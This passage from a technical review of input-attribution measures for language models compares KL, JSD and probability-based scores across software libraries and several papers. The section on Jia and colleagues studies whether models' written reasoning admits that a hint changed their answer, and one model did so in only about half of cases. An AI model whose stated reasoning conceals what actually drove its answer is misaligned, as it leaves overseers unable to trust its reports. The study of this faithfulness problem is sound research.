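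The evidence for the method is thin. On a medical prompt, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's rankings of words by importance had a correlation of only 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two of seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this to mean that the models are sensitive to different words. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since they found that the correlations fluctuated when the samples were small. There was no independent record of which words the models had used. The method also depends on the embedding model and on finding suitable neighbours for each token, as the paper acknowledges.

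### Inseq, PyTorch and Captum

Software libraries also make some of these choices, and their function names don't always reveal them. Inseq, a library for explaining text generation, compares an "original" input with a "contrast" input. With the full input as the original and the reduced input as the contrast, the source code in its online documentation gives these results for Paris under removal A:

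| Inseq function | Result | Usual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| P-CXMI, bits | −0.485 | 0.485 |
| Perplexity, full input | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| Perplexity, reduced input | 1.62 | 2.00 |

Inseq computes forward KL divergence over the whole vocabulary by default, but the user can restrict it to the top k tokens or to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Inseq applies the softmax after this filter, which rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

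P-CXMI, the log ratio for a single word, comes out negative because the code negates the logarithm of original over contrast. To get the usual sign, the user has to pass the reduced input as the original. A related function for "in-context PVI" returns the same quantity in nats, −0.336. The log-probability version of the probability difference returns the same change with the opposite sign, +0.336.

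The perplexity function raises 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy is in nats, so the base should be e. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets a perplexity of 1.62 instead of 2. The error doesn't change the order of single-token scores, but it shrinks the ratios between them. For removal A, the ratio is 1.26 instead of 1.40. A later release may have corrected the function, and running an installed version on a token with a known probability of 0.5 will show whether it has the error.

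Inseq calculates KL with kl_div, a function from PyTorch, the machine-learning library on which Inseq is built. For KL(p‖q), kl_div unexpectedly takes the log-probabilities of q first and p second. Swapping them gives reverse KL. The function expects p as ordinary probabilities unless the user sets an option for logarithms, as Inseq does. By default, it averages over all the entries instead of adding them, so removal A would score 0.023, a quarter of the correct value. With a real vocabulary, the result would be tens of thousands of times too small.

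The *LLM Attribution Classes* in Captum, another explanation library, measure the change in the log-probability or probability of a target response. They use log-probability by default, which is more practical for long responses. Most of the supported methods give scores for each token as well as for the whole response, but LIME and KernelSHAP give scores only for the whole response.

If the user doesn't supply the target text, Captum generates up to 25 tokens with greedy decoding, so the result describes that one response and is not an estimate of KL. By default, Captum scores the response one token at a time to match how the model generates text. Scoring the whole response in a single pass is faster but can give slightly different logits, so the original and altered inputs should be scored the same way.

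## How well do the measures identify input the model relied on?

A measure can be calculated correctly and still identify text the model didn't rely on. Testing for this requires an independent record of which words the model used, and no such record exists for large language models. Researchers have instead used evidence that people marked in the input, or checked whether the model's written reasoning mentions what influenced it. Either can differ from what happened inside the model, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the measure is wrong.

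### ARC-JSD and annotated evidence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, tested JSD on answers that a model bases on supplied documents. Their method, ARC-JSD, generates an answer from the full context, then removes one sentence at a time and recomputes the model's token probabilities for the same answer. A sentence's score is the JSD between the probabilities with and without that sentence, summed over the answer's tokens. An attribution counts as correct if the highest-scoring sentence is one that the dataset's annotators marked as evidence.

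| Dataset | Questions | Average sentences of context |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (English part) | 440 | 4.8 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 |

Questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents. If only one sentence is marked, a sentence chosen at random would be the right one about one time in five on TyDi QA and about one time in 94 on MuSiQue.

The study compared ARC-JSD with three existing methods on four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. ALTI-Logit adds up each input's contribution to the answer's logits, layer by layer. MIRAGE uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input. ContextCite runs the model on 32 or 256 versions of the context with different sentences missing, and fits a linear model to the probability of the answer. Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD improved accuracy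 on MuSiQue by an average of about 10.7 per cent over these methods.

That improvement can't be credited to JSD alone, because ContextCite also removes sentences in a different pattern. A better test of the measure kept the rest of ARC-JSD and replaced JSD with KL, total variation, Wasserstein distance or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Wasserstein distance is the smallest total amount of probability that must be moved to turn p into q, with each move weighted by how much the two tokens differ. MMD compares p and q using a table of similarities between tokens.

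JSD had the best balance of accuracy and computation on all three datasets. KL takes as much computation as JSD, so its worse balance must come from lower accuracy. The paper gives these accuracies only in charts. It also doesn't state which direction of KL it used or how it treated probabilities near zero, although it notes that both choices can change the ranking of sentences.

The annotations mark the sentences that should matter to someone answering the question, which may not be the ones the model used. The answer may have come from training or from an unmarked sentence. In the cases where the top sentence matched the annotation, GPT-4.1 judged 98.9 to 99.8 per cent of the answers correct. ARC-JSD therefore almost never ranked a marked sentence first when the answer was wrong. A good measure should behave this way, since a wrong answer probably came from somewhere else, but the test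 counts an unmarked top sentence as an error even when the answer is wrong. However good the measure was, its reported accuracy could hardly exceed the share of questions the model answered correctly.

The scores of individual tokens look sensible. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" has the highest JSD. But the sentence scores printed with some examples don't fit the definition. The source of the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" has a score of 41.86. A sum of JSDs can't exceed one bit per token, so this score would need at least 42 tokens, but the answer has only four words. Either the printed scores are on a different scale or they cover more than the visible answer.

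### Do the reasons for preferring JSD hold up?

Li and colleagues object to total variation because it measures how much probability moved but not where it went. In their example, three output tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05 on the full input. One removal moves 0.05 from the third token to the second, and the first remains the most likely. Another removal moves 0.05 from the first token to the second, and the second becomes the most likely. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases.

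The example is sound, but JSD does worse on it:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after removal | 0.52, 0.48, 0.00 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.05 |
| Δp | 0 | 0.05 |
| Perplexity ratio for the first token | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL, nats | infinite | 0.005 |
| JSD, nats | 0.018 | 0.0013 |

JSD is about 14 times as high for the removal that did not change the answer, because the third token's probability fell to zero. Only Δp and the perplexity ratio rank the removals in the order Li and colleagues want. If what matters is whether the answer changes, their example supports measuring the answer's probability.

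Their main objection to KL is that it becomes extremely large when the model gives almost no probability on the reduced input to a token that the full input supported. Forward KL limits this problem by weighting each token by its probability on the full input. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to a millionth of that, it adds only 0.14 nats. The very large values come from tokens that were likely on the full input and almost impossible after the removal, and these are often words that the removed sentence supplied.

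JSD's upper limit can even make the ranking worse when a method adds up scores over tokens. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the probability of a birth year from 0.99 to 0.001, and removing another lowers the probability of 40 routine tokens from 0.70 to 0.50 each. If each position has only one alternative token, forward KL is 6.8 nats for the sentence with the birth year and 3.3 for the other. The summed JSDs are 0.66 and 0.84 nats, so JSD ranks the wrong sentence first. This may be rare in practice, and the charts suggest JSD worked better on these datasets, but an upper limit alone doesn't make the ranking more reliable.

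The paper also argues for the limit because it allows comparisons between layers of a network, a second use of the method. That isn't an advantage when ranking sentences by their effect on one final output.

The objection to Wasserstein distance and MMD is stronger. Both require someone to decide how different any two tokens are, and Qwen2's vocabulary has about 152,000 of them. "Paris" is closer to "Party" than to "Lyon" in spelling, and distances based on embeddings depend on which embeddings are used. Treating all pairs of tokens as equally different avoids the decision, but Wasserstein distance then equals total variation, and MMD becomes the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Both would then tie on the three-token example. The objection mostly disappears for an output such as a star rating, where the distances between answers are obvious.

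### PECoRe and context-dependent words

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) includes an early direct comparison of KL with scores based on a single probability. In its method, PECoRe, a system translates a sentence with access to the preceding sentences and then scores the same translation without them. PECoRe selects every word whose score is more than one standard deviation above the average for that example. The researchers compared the selected words with those labelled as context-dependent in two datasets.

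The evaluation used 250 English–French examples from subtitles, in which "it" or "they" needs a French pronoun of the right gender, and 400 handwritten examples. Some of the handwritten examples also concern pronouns, and others concern lexical choice, where an English word has several possible translations. In the handwritten examples, the researchers labelled the context-dependent words automatically by finding the words that differ between paired examples. The three translation models were trained on inputs with zero to four preceding sentences, so an input without context resembled some of their training data.

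The comparison covered KL, P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio. For the translated word, P-CXMI is ln(p/q) and the likelihood ratio is p/(p + q). Both rise with p/q, so they always put words in the same order and can select different words only because of where the cut-off falls. Suppose context makes one word in a ten-word translation 100 times as likely, makes another three times as likely and doesn't affect the other eight. The likelihood ratios are 0.99, 0.75 and 0.50, and the cut-off of about 0.73 selects two words. The P-CXMI scores are 4.61, 1.10 and 0, and the cut-off of about 1.95 selects only one.

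KL did as well as or better than the two single-probability scores, so Sarti and colleagues chose it for the rest of their study. They infer from this result that changes among the less likely words contain useful information. A fourth score, the share of the gradient that falls on the context, did poorly.

The single-probability scores did well on the examples that the model translated correctly only with the context, but less well on the full test sets, particularly for lexical choice. The results for their larger OpusMT model help to explain this:

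| Test set | Correct with context | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns in handwritten examples | 68% | 31% |
| Lexical choice in handwritten examples | 38% | 10% |

For lexical choice, 28 per cent of the translations were correct with or without the context, perhaps because the model picked the most common meaning. The labels still mark those words as dependent on context, so an accurate measure could give them a low score and be penalised for it. The smaller set, by contrast, contains only examples in which the context changed the model's choice of word, so a score based on that word's probability is almost bound to do well.

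When the researchers examined the apparent false alarms, they found that some were words that did depend on context but had no label, because the labels covered only pronouns or ambiguous words. In unannotated text, KL helped to find a case where a model translated a score of "26-00" as "26:00" when the previous sentence contained the time "10:00", and as "26" without that sentence. The model's output depended on the time, which no annotator would mark as relevant to the score.

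As with ARC-JSD, the labels show what should matter to a reader, not what the model used. Sarti and colleagues describe their subject as plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement, and acknowledge in an appendix that plausibility doesn't imply faithfulness.

PECoRe is also meant to find the context words responsible for each selected word. For this step, the researchers computed the gradient of either Δp or KL with respect to the context words. Both gradients were more robust than attention weights across the datasets, though results varied a lot between examples.

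### Blocking the prompt or the written reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, replaced annotated evidence with a different check, which depends on what a model discloses. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their account, the reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning and doesn't bypass it. They block attention in two ways and compute a forward KL for each:

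direct effect = KL(normal answer ‖ answer with attention to the prompt blocked)

necessity = KL(normal answer ‖ answer with attention to the reasoning blocked)

Faithful reasoning should have a low direct effect and a high necessity. The direct-effect test blocks only the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, so the reasoning tokens can still attend to it. Their internal states may therefore pass on information that is not in the written reasoning, and the direct effect would not measure this.

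For comparison, the study also used gradients to calculate the answer's sensitivity to each token, then took the share of that sensitivity that fell on the prompt or on the reasoning. Another score was the entropy of the answer when a separate model read only the reasoning.

To check the scores, Jia and colleagues gave two models questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, with and without a hint. They kept the cases where the hint changed the answer and had four other language models judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B was the more faithful model by this criterion, acknowledging the influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, compared with 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

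Only the entropy and gradient scores put the models in the expected order. The KL necessity score showed a significant difference in the wrong direction, with a smaller change for Qwen3-8B when its reasoning was blocked. Jia and colleagues conclude that the score is biased but don't identify the cause.

One possible cause is that the hint is still in the prompt. If a model writes "the hint suggests B" and answers B, it may answer B again when its reasoning is blocked, because it still has the original hint. The KL would then be small even if the reasoning accurately described the hint's influence. Another possible cause is that blocking disrupts one model more than the other. When the normal answer is nearly certain, forward KL is close to the surprisal of that answer after blocking, so a model whose output is badly disrupted without its reasoning would have a high score for that reason alone.

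The criterion may also be a poor match for necessity, because it tests whether the reasoning mentions the hint rather than whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues say that reasoning can have one of these properties without the other. With only two models, even a meaningless score would rank them in the expected order half the time, so the result is weak support for the gradient scores too. It is better evidence that the KL score isn't enough on its own to measure faithfulness.

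### Why KL can rise and then fall with entropy

Jia and colleagues found a different problem with the direct-effect score. In a model they had trained to repair code until its answers were almost deterministic, the score depended strongly on the entropy of the normal answer, but it didn't consistently rise or fall as entropy increased. The corresponding gradient score changed much more smoothly. The researchers suggest that large KL values partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

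The arithmetic of KL can produce such a pattern even when the block always removes the same amount of support. Suppose there are two possible answers, and blocking the prompt always lowers the log-odds of the predicted one by 4:

| Probability before | Probability after | Entropy before, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.603 |
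| 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.365 | 1.523 |
| 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.582 | 1.660 |
| 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 1.325 |

KL rises by a factor of about 100 and then falls, although the change in log-odds is the same in every row. The top row shows the saturation that also affects Δp.

KL can be very large as well as very small when the distributions are peaked. If the model is nearly certain of one answer before the block and of another afterwards, forward KL is roughly the gap between the two answers' logits after the block. A gap of 15 gives about 15 nats and a gap of 25 gives about 25, though the answer changed just as completely in both cases. KL can therefore vary widely among confident answers for reasons that have little to do with how much the model used the prompt.

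Jia and colleagues still use KL as a supporting measure. In an arithmetic task with hints, the direct-effect score generally distinguished ordinary training from training methods meant to make the reasoning more faithful. They also suggest it for models whose weights are unavailable. The researcher gives an open model the original model's prompt, reasoning and answer, then blocks attention in the open model. The result is only a rough guide, because it shows whether the open model needs the prompt or the reasoning. If the open model can solve the problem without the reasoning, the necessity score will be low even if the original model depended on the reasoning.

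In the same arithmetic task, they changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning and computed

balance = (KL for the reasoning − KL for the prompt)/(KL for the reasoning + KL for the prompt)

If changing the hint in the reasoning gives a KL of 0.30 and changing it in the prompt gives 0.10, the balance is 0.50. The balance is more robust than either KL alone because a factor that scales both KLs equally cancels out. With ordinary training, the balance became more negative over time, so the answers depended increasingly on the hint in the prompt. With three of the four alternative methods, it stayed near or above zero.

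### Unfamiliar inputs

A large output change can come from the damage that removal does to the input rather than from losing the information in the removed tokens. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, changing how the same words were removed shifted accuracy by 10 points or more in some cases. None of the measures can separate the two causes, because each compares only p and q.

KL and JSD are particularly sensitive to disturbance from the removal itself. Neither can be negative, so any disturbance raises the score, even if the removed text was irrelevant. Li and colleagues estimate the typical noise in their sentence scores at about 0.02 bits. Δp and the log of the perplexity ratio can be positive or negative, so some of the disturbance may cancel when a researcher averages over many inputs. But if damaged inputs generally make the model less confident, those averages will also be too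 high.

Training a model on reduced inputs helps, as in PECoRe, but someone studying a finished model can't do this. The usual control is to remove random text of the same length and compare the scores. If random sentences score nearly as high as the supposed evidence, most of the change probably comes from removing any text of that length, rather than from losing the evidence. This control is imperfect because some positions matter more than others to an input's grammar or format.

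Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the effects in another way. They run the reduced input once with attention calculated as usual and once with the attention weights fixed at their values for the full input. With fixed weights, the output changes mainly because the removed tokens' content is missing, not because the model redirects its attention to other words. Fixing the weights excludes one kind of side effect, but it also prevents the model from adapting to the missing text as it normally would.

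### Duplicated evidence

Removing one sentence at a time can also hide a real influence, because it gives low scores to duplicated evidence, such as the two sentences that name Paris.

An example in the ARC-JSD paper probably shows this. The question asks for the birth date of the person who was part of the Swedish band Ratata. The model answers that Mauro Scocco was born on 11 September 1962, and the sentence with that date has a score of 18.64. To answer, the model also has to connect Scocco with the band. One sentence says that he was its singer, and another says that he continued as a solo artist after Ratata. These two sentences score only 0.11 and 0.03, presumably because the model can still make the connection when only one of them is removed.

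Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used none of the passages if no sentence scores above 0.02 bits. This advice can fail when more than one sentence states the answer. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.98 when the context has two sentences that state it, 0.97 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Removing either sentence alone gives a JSD of less than 0.001 bits, so following the advice would mean reporting that the model answered from memory. Removing both gives a JSD of 0.69 bits.

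A run with the whole context removed would reveal this mistake, as the gap score does when two chunks both state the answer. Finding the duplicates takes more work. MuSiQue contexts average about 94 sentences, which makes 4,371 pairs to test, and testing pairs may not be enough if a fact appears three times.

Removing random sets of sentences, as ContextCite does, takes less computation, because some of the sets will contain both copies of a repeated sentence. If each sentence is missing from half of the runs, both copies are missing from a quarter of them. Fitting a linear model to the results then gives each copy half of the total effect, whereas removing one sentence at a time gives each copy almost none. This advantage may not show up in a test of whether the top-ranked sentence matches the annotation, since a method can pass by finding one clear piece of evidence.

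All four measures have this problem. If p and q are nearly equal after one copy is removed, Δp, KL, JSD and the log of the perplexity ratio are all close to zero.

### Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Scores can also differ because more text is removed for one explanation than for another. With ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the researcher can easily control this by deleting the same number of tokens for every explanation. The soft versions, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan introduced in 2024, don't have a set number of deletions because they use an explanation's importance scores, from 0 to 1, as probabilities.

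A token with a score of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the input when soft sufficiency is measured, and a 90 per cent chance of being removed when soft comprehensiveness is measured. Removing a token here means replacing its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's first layer, with zeros. The soft measures were designed to use the whole range of scores and to avoid the unnatural inputs that result from deleting all the top-ranked tokens at once.

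The output change is the Hellinger distance between p and q. Write H₀ for the distance when every token is replaced by zeros. Then

soft sufficiency = (H₀ − distance when important tokens tend to stay)/H₀, or zero if this is negative

soft comprehensiveness = (distance when important tokens tend to go)/H₀

If H₀ is 0.80, and the distance is 0.30 when the important tokens tend to be kept and 0.60 when they tend to be removed, soft sufficiency is 0.625 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.75. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for the ordinary sufficiency score.

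Huang and Chan point out that an explanation can improve its results simply by giving higher scores to everything. The expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the importance scores. Higher scores therefore keep more of the input in that test and remove more of it in the comprehensiveness test, and both tend to raise the result. They demonstrated the effect on IMDB film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. These are some of the methods they compared:

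| Source of importance scores | Expected tokens kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

In the full comparison, random numbers did better on soft sufficiency than every real explanation method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own and one of seven tested. Random numbers kept about ten times as many tokens as Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each token's representation.

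### Fixing the expected share of tokens

Their correction raises every importance score to the same power, α, chosen so that the average score equals a target share, π. For example, suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The average is 0.325, so the expected number of tokens kept is 1.3. If π = 0.5, then α = ½, because the square roots of the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The expected number kept is now 2, and the tokens' ranking is unchanged. Applying this correction to every method makes them all keep the same number of tokens on average.

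The corrected scores are called π-Soft-NS (sufficiency) and π-Soft-NC (comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan calculated both for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples at each value, and summarised the results by the area under the curve. The correction removes a difference between explanation methods that is unrelated to explanation quality, while normalised AOPC removes such a difference between models.

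The evaluation covered eight explanation methods and random scores on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with three classification and two text-generation datasets. The correction clearly improved the results. With it, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, at 0.427 for Llama and 0.365 for Mistral, while the explanation methods averaged at least 0.459 and 0.419.

Comprehensiveness was less convincing. Random scores averaged a comprehensiveness of 0.779 with one model, higher than three real methods, and 0.499 with the other, higher than two. With the second model, they had the highest comprehensiveness on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. Scattering zero vectors at random may disrupt a short sentence as much as removing its most important words does. If so, much of the measured change comes from the disruption, and controlling the number of removed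 tokens doesn't correct for it.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with both models. Its lead was very small with one model (0.520 against 0.517 for the next method). Its lead with the other (0.919 against 0.887) depends on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. BoolQ scores with that model ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, far above those for the other datasets. Scores can exceed 1 because zeroing some tokens may change the output more than zeroing all of them.

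In the curves for individual values of π, the real methods had an advantage over random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the models need a lot of surrounding text to do these tasks or because the explanations put the most important words in the wrong order.

Fixing the expected number of tokens doesn't equalise the information in them, since a name and a comma each count as one token. The power adjustment also can't change a score of exactly zero. If an explanation gives zero to 70 per cent of the tokens, no positive power can raise the average score above 0.3, so the adjustment can't achieve a target share above 0.3. Huang and Chan acknowledge that an input with some of its vectors set to zero may still be unlike any natural text.
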